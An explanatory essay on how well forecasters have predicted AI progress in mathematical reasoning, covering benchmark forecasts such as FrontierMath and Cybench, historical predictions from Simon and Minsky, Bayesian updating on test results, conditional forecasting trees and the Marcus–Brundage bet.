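FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, has much harder problems with answers that a computer can check. A doctoral student might spend several days on one. How well people forecast its scores depends a lot on when they answer and how far ahead they look.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents had a good starting point, because OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Their forecasts were less accurate, and too low, on two other tests. They forecast 62% on Cybench, a test of computer hacking, and the result was 82%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they forecast 60% and the result was 72.6%.

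Forecasts for 2030 did far worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from the 339 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The median expert predicted a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. The score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

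Scores also rose on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI released the tier's 50 problems in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if every error had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect solver would still have scored about 58% on the original problems, so most of the rise must be real.

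One reason for such misses is that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model starts at 5%, or one right answer for every 19 wrong ones, and the ratio of right to wrong answers doubles every two months. After four months the score is about 17%. A forecaster who extends that gain in a straight line expects about 42% after a year, but the score will be about 77%. Todd, who took part in the panel, lists this kind of mistake among the reasons his forecasts were too slow.

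### Open problems and publishable theorems

Researchers expected original mathematics to take longest. According to Todd, the median date for solving a famous open problem in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey was about 2054, slightly later than in the previous round. Murphy and colleagues' panel was more hopeful, but its question also counted solutions reached with substantial help from an AI. The median expert gave a 60% chance of such a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

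In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Mathematicians have yet to validate it, which Todd says could take several years. He adds that by October AI "had solved hundreds more important open problems", but the Economist article he links to attributes this claim to OpenAI. If the results hold up, the survey date was 28 years too late. Even if some fail, few researchers in 2024 expected a serious attempt so soon. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

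The 2016 task about publishable theorems is harder to settle. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved so many theorems that the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but a closer look made this less certain. The survey's wording is stricter, since the machine must routinely prove publishable theorems unaided and also choose which theorems to prove. Many of the year's best-known results answer questions that people had already posed.

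Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises an expert panel's report that lists mathematics among several fields people believed were beyond AI's reach. This overstates the earlier view, since researchers in 2016 expected publishable theorems from AI to come late but did not rule them out.

### Which forecasters came closest

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well across all subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, on topics from renewable energy to nuclear weapons. The experts did better on the AI questions. For the Olympiad and three benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for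 the superforecasters.

Todd's October 2026 review extends the comparison to the following 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His evidence includes superforecasters' prediction that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

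Todd's general finding that forecasters were too slow is well supported, but the ranking is less secure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, superforecasters were marginally closer than experts, with a median of 3.5 hours against 3.4. The questions also overlap, because mathematics, programming and long software tasks all depend on the same few models, so one surprise counts as several misses. Todd identifies that surprise himself, writing that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many forecasters, including him, assumed a pace between the old one and the new one.

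How accurate company leaders' forecasts look depends on how a grader treats lateness. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took between six and 18. That is up to three times as long as promised, and the same proportional error would stretch a ten-year forecast to 30 years. AI Forecast Ledger counts any missed deadline as a miss. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. Three of the four misses were company leaders' predictions for the end of 2025: Dario Amodei's on how much code AI would write, Sam Altman's on AI agents joining the workforce, and Elon Musk's on AI being smarter than any human. The fourth was Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

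The ledger covers the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest, so one success in five is a poor estimate of how often leaders are right. But its stricter rule is better for someone planning for a particular year, who needs to know whether a deadline will be met.

The scenario *AI 2027* is a clearer case of a forecast that expected progress too soon, because its writers made measurable predictions and later graded them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the numerical measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At that rate, a result that the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 months. The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions, since averaging them one by one instead of by category gave 75% even in February. However, the scenario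 underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### Earlier predictions of machine reasoning

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the MIT group behind the summer vision project, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

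The chess prediction came true after 39 years, when Deep Blue won in 1997. The theorem prediction took about as long, if one counts the 1996 computer proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Both took about four times as long as predicted. Machines still cannot do all human work, which was predicted for 1985.

Some forecasts of mathematical reasoning have been decades too early, and others decades too late. In 1958 Simon and Newell had just seen their own programs prove theorems in elementary logic, and they expected harder mathematics to follow soon. Researchers in 2016 had seen deep learning succeed at images but do little mathematics, and they expected progress in mathematics to take much longer. Both groups may have relied too much on what had worked recently. A forecaster today who extends the gains of 2026 in mathematics to all reasoning is in a similar position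 to Simon, although with far more evidence.

The many wrong dates have also inspired a joke called Platt's law, that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Zhang and colleagues found some support for it in 2019, when they resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date by which high-level machine intelligence was given a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait had grown. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The later AI Impacts surveys do not fit the law, since the expected wait has shrunk by more than half since 2016.

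### Tasks with a clear score

Grading a forecast requires a question with a definite answer, and so does training a model by reinforcement learning. The tasks on which people can score forecasts are therefore often the tasks on which models improve fastest. Forecasters who underestimate progress on these tasks may not be underestimating progress on reasoning in general.

A researcher at Open Philanthropy checked the forecasts from a Metaculus tournament and found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, such as computing power, the number of papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd's review found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, but had underestimated how fast revenue at the AI companies would grow.

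Clear scoring does not lead to success unless researchers also put in enough effort. Angry Birds, a game in which the player knocks down towers with a catapult, keeps an exact score and had its own annual AI competition. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to beat the best players within three years, the shortest forecast for any task in the survey, but neither Levermore nor Alexander could find a program that had done so by 2023. Large laboratories had little reason to try. The survey asked only whether a leading laboratory *could* do it, so the forecast may have been right, but nobody can tell without an attempt.

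Companies' priorities may also affect their models' scores. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models have long been better at software and worse at mathematics than their general level suggests, and that the gap in mathematics may be closing. If all these skills came from one general ability to reason, the differences between companies should be smaller.

New benchmarks are also biased, because their designers usually choose problems that current models fail but that seem within reach. A reader of Steinhardt's first review pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader suggested starting forecasts from the typical rise in scores on new benchmarks. This might have improved the MATH forecasts, but it would be little help in forecasting abilities that nobody has found a way to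 test.

Clear scoring may partly explain why perception was once ranked ahead of reasoning. In 2012 developers had ImageNet's labelled photographs but nothing comparable for reasoning. Once they could generate large numbers of mathematical problems with checkable answers, mathematics advanced quickly too. If so, the researchers of 2016 were wrong about mathematics because they did not foresee how easy it would become to train models on it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

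Test designers are now running out of problems of this kind. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that a new reasoning benchmark can no longer be at once text-only, quick to complete, easy to grade and harder for machines than for human experts. Designers who give up easy grading can test how well machines decide what is worth proving, the part of the 2016 theorem task that a proof checker cannot score.

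## Evidence that would shorten or lengthen the estimates

In September 2026, several experts reacted differently to the same GPT-6 Astra results. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the model impressive but not AGI, and said the key question was how robust its new abilities were.

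People can disagree like this without anyone making a mistake, because how much a result changes a person's estimate depends on how strongly they expected it.

### One result, two updates

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that general reasoning in machines is near and a 70% chance that it is decades away. A model then passes a test that she thought it had an 80% chance of passing if general reasoning was near and a 40% chance if it was decades away. Her probability that it is near should rise from 30% to about 46%.

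New belief = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 = 46%

The fraction is the chance that both general reasoning is near and the model passes, divided by the total chance that the model passes.

A colleague also starts at 30%, but he thinks developers can get a model through this test by training it on similar problems, so he gives it a 70% chance of passing even if general reasoning is decades away. A pass raises his estimate only to 0.24 / 0.73, or 33%.

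This can change a forecast date a lot. Suppose general reasoning will arrive in 2030 if the first view is right, and has a 3% chance of arriving each year from 2026 if the second is right. Before the test, both forecasters give a 50% chance of arrival by about 2037. After the test, her 50% date moves to 2030 and his to about 2036.

If the model had failed, her belief would have dropped to 12.5% and his to 22%. Before the test, she had a 52% chance of moving to 46% and a 48% chance of moving to 12.5%, which average to the 30% she started with. A forecaster who expects the next result to bring her date forward should therefore bring it forward now. By this reasoning, a long run of revisions in one direction, like Hassabis's in 2026, suggests that the earlier forecasts put too low a probability on fast progress.

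Fast progress can lengthen a forecaster's estimate if they thought it might be faster still. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt notes that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But he had thought that much larger training runs might produce a big jump that year, and none came. He therefore lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Someone who had expected the historical pace would have moved their estimate earlier on the same data. By August 2026, Greenblatt's 50% date had moved earlier, to 2030 or 2031.

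### Another full score

Models have reached top scores on so many benchmarks that forecasters who expect abstract reasoning soon and those who expect it much later both predict that this will continue. Suppose a forecaster gives the early view a 30% chance of being right. She thinks models have a 95% chance of reaching the top of a new benchmark within two years if the early view is right, and an 85% chance if the later view is right. If models succeed, her 30% rises to only 32%. If they fail, it drops much further, to 12.5%.

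Chollet described a different imbalance in January 2025, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reprinted. He wrote that a system that failed his test had almost no ability to adapt to the unfamiliar, while one that passed had some, but that passing was little indication of how close the system was to human intelligence. A pass is even weaker evidence if the system relied on shortcuts.

Full scores on several tests also provide less evidence when the results are related. Suppose a model that reasons abstractly has a 0.8 chance of passing each of two tests, and a model that doesn't has a 0.4 chance. Passing the first test raises a 30% belief that a model reasons abstractly to 46%. Passing the second raises it to 63% if the results are otherwise independent, but leaves it at 46% if every model that passes the first test is sure to pass the second. Tests of mathematics, programming and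 grid puzzles fall between these two cases, since the same few models take them all after similar training.

Averaging many benchmarks does not remove the problem, because the result depends on which ones are included. In the first days after Astra's release, Pixel Magazine found that Epoch AI's index ranked the model clearly first, while Artificial Analysis's index ranked it level with its predecessor and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

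### Choosing questions before the answers are in

Forecasters can avoid some of these difficulties by deciding in advance what a result would mean. They can do this with conditional forecasts, which give a probability assuming that some other event has or has not happened. For example, someone might give AGI a 60% chance by 2035 if a robot can cook in unfamiliar kitchens by 2029, and 25% if not. If AI Impacts had collected forecasts like these, researchers would know more about why its date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

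A question is good if its answer is likely to change the forecast a lot. Averaged over passes and failures, the test in the example above moves the first forecaster by about 17 percentage points and her colleague by about four. Asking about a spectacular event can be less useful than the test is to either of them. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the near view and a 0.01% chance on the other, seeing it happen would raise a 30% belief in the near view to 98%. But it will almost certainly not happen, so the forecaster should expect to move by less than half a percentage point on average.

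McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this idea to look for better questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's method had four steps:

1. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
2. Each then named events that would greatly change that estimate and that had at least a 10% chance of happening. Later events could depend on earlier ones, which gives the "tree" its branches.
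3. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with definite answers.
4. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about extinction if it did or did not happen.

The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average.

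The scale runs up to 100%, the value of learning the final answer. The best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3%. The next, at 3.6%, was about AI systems restricting people's rights, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. A question about revenue from deep learning came third at 1.7%. A well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test scored 0.27%, and a popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%.

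These scores measure what people would learn about extinction, so they can't be applied directly to estimates of dates. A superforecaster might learn a lot from a Turing test about when machines will reason, but think extinction is very unlikely whatever the result. The experts, who were more worried about AI, put more weight on advanced capabilities than the superforecasters did. The method would work just as well for the date of AGI, though, and the low scores of the popular questions are a reason not to choose evidence by how famous it is.

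### Two groups that hardly moved

The institute also asked whether people who disagree about AI can resolve their disagreements by looking for such questions together. The report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* used this approach. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes it as asking people many conditional questions about one final outcome and comparing which events matter to each person.

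In the spring of 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI spent eight weeks on the project. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

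One of the best questions the two groups found was whether the evaluators now called METR would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could operate autonomously in certain dangerous ways. A typical pair was nearly 23 points apart, and the groups expected the answer to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

The groups could explain each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. They differed over how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities, and over what to assume before looking at any evidence. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Disagreements about dates may also come partly from different starting assumptions. Someone who thinks new technology nearly always takes longer than its makers expect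 will need a lot of evidence to accept a date of 2028.

Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. That is reasonable if the peers have seen new evidence, but when experts revise their estimates in response to each other, the estimates can change a lot with very little evidence.

### Marcus's lists and bets

Marcus has committed to more detailed tests than most sceptics have. In May 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a wager in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Fortune (2022) lists the five tasks: follow a film, answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text, cook in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and convert mathematical proofs written in English into a form a computer can check. The stake on offer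 reached $500,000.

In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong, and *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* describes how an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. In August 2026 Musk predicted superhuman AI for all digital work by the end of 2027, and Marcus repeated his $1 million offer. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk did not respond either time.

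Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Four are within reach of ordinary adults, two require an expert, and four would stretch the most able people:

- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
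- Experts: write sound legal briefs without invented cases, and write 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- The most able people: write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and convert proofs into checkable form.

Marcus and Brundage left cooking and other physical tasks out of their bet. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if he is more than 91% likely to win. A panel of judges decides the result, and a system may use roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task.

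In September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at approximately zero. He has a stake in that count, and the judges have not ruled. He had forecast that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025. An earlier review, *2025 in AI predictions*, graded that forecast as correct but said AI might have passed the reading task. The counts differ partly because the standards are strict. For example, a system must convert proofs from 20 papers without a single failure, and learn almost any new video game, not just the simple ones in ARC-AGI-3.

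Outside forecasters expected Marcus to win this bet and lose the earlier one. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* puts his chance of winning at 83%, and the chance that AI will complete more than two of his earlier tasks before 2030 at 96%.

A win for Marcus would be weak evidence about ordinary reasoning. A system could fail only at writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries, which hardly any person could do, and still finish with seven of the ten tasks, one fewer than Brundage needs. Suppose Brundage has a 15% chance of winning if general reasoning is near and a 1% chance if it is decades away. Someone who starts with a 30% belief that it is near should then raise that to 87% if Brundage wins, but lower it only to 27% if he loses.

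### When nobody can think of a harder test

After o3's high scores in December 2024, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that AGI will be here when people find it impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This test has no set list of tasks, and he explained that passing ARC-AGI does not amount to AGI. Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* reports the foundation's version, which adds that AGI has not arrived as long as anyone can still find such problems.

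By that standard, it had not arrived in November 2026. Many of the problems of this kind that are easiest to find are now visual, like the questions in HumanSightBench. A criterion from the designer of the best-known reasoning test may therefore depend on perception for now.

The criterion is demanding, since one odd gap, such as trouble reading clocks, is enough to delay AGI. It is also hard to tell when it has been met, because designers may fail to think of suitable tasks that still exist. A forecaster can instead measure how long each new test lasts before a model passes 80% on it. The first ARC-AGI appeared in 2019 and lasted about five years. The second lasted at most 16 months, and the third eight. Forecasters would have good reason to shorten their estimates if models pass 80% on ARC-AGI-4 within weeks, and to lengthen them if it lasts for years.

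### What would make early forecasters wait longer

Forecasters who give early dates have named some results that would change their minds. Greenblatt's main marker is a system that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month. In 2025 he gave this about a 25% chance by the start of 2028. He thought automating the engineering side of AI research would take about two more years, and automating the rest another 3 to 18 months. If systems are still far from the marker in 2028, a forecaster who shares his model should give a later date.

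Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He lists several things that would delay it. Systems may need to learn continuously in a way that written notes can't replace. A shortage of computing power, which he expects in about 2028, may slow the search for better methods more than he thinks. Progress may also be harder at the top of the human range, where there is less to train on. The first two would show up in measurements within a few years, but the third might be visible only once systems had matched most professionals.

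### Results that separate the two views

The most useful evidence would be likely on one view and unlikely on the other. The results below are examples, not agreed thresholds.

| Evidence | Would shorten estimates | Would lengthen estimates |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts at unseen kinds of task | Models already on sale do nearly as well as people on the day a new kind of test appears | Each new kind of test starts near zero, and scores rise only after developers train on similar tasks |
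| Learning from few examples | A model learns an unfamiliar skill from as much practice as a person needs, and keeps it | Scores keep rising, but each new skill still takes many times more practice |
| Transfer from text to images and physical settings | A model that finds a rule in text also finds it in a picture and applies it to real objects | Text scores rise while the same rules defeat the model in pictures or with a robot arm |
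| Reliability over long work | 80% success on month-long tasks by early 2028 | The length of task at 50% success keeps growing while the length at 80% or 99% stalls |
| Pace of automated research | Outsiders measure a growing speedup at several companies, including on work that is hard to check | The speedup stays near two although AI does more and more of the work |

After ARC-AGI-3 was released, developers may have built models that explore better in general, or they may have trained on many similar games. The later record of 81% cannot by itself show which happened. A score from the day of release can, because nobody has had time to prepare. But designers favour tasks that existing models fail, so a fairer experiment would fix the tasks before any model had tried them.

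Astra did impressively well at learning the games from few examples. With OpenAI's memory features, it took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people, according to Live Science. In driving, however, people learn much faster than machines. Teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo, according to the subtitle of Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. That figure exaggerates the gap because teenagers start with about 16 years of seeing and moving, but learner drivers also remember each lesson. Dwarkesh (2025) treats this kind of continual learning as central to his own forecast dates, and finds it hard to get humanlike work out of language models.

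A prediction about such a test needs to state the test's conditions. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence included game play among its predictions for the year. To pass, a system would have to play Pokémon or a game of similar difficulty at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only a general-purpose harness. Without the last two conditions, a developer could pass by preparing the model for the game.

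A test of transfer should score the rule separately from the answer, because a model can state the right rule for a picture puzzle and still produce the wrong grid, as o3 sometimes did. Evidence from physical settings is still discouraging. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use comes close to 1% of a person's productivity. This is relevant to abstract reasoning only if robots fail because they cannot transfer rules they use correctly in text to physical tasks.

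Greenblatt's marker for long work has become more plausible since he set it. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks with 80% success. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 5.4 doublings longer. At one doubling every four months, a model would reach that length around the start of 2028, which Greenblatt had thought unlikely. But progress has been slower on OpenAI's real research tasks, which is a reason to doubt that the trend will carry over to ordinary work.

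METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic has already changed the AI Futures group's dates. An estimate from another company would be more informative than a repeat at Anthropic, because it would not share the same internal data. If superhuman AI researchers have not appeared by the end of 2027, the group's forecast will look wrong, but its dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Live Science reports that safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Forecasters will have to find out whether a lack of visible progress came from technical limits or from companies' decisions to hold back, because only technical limits would justify lengthening estimates of when AI could reach a given capability.
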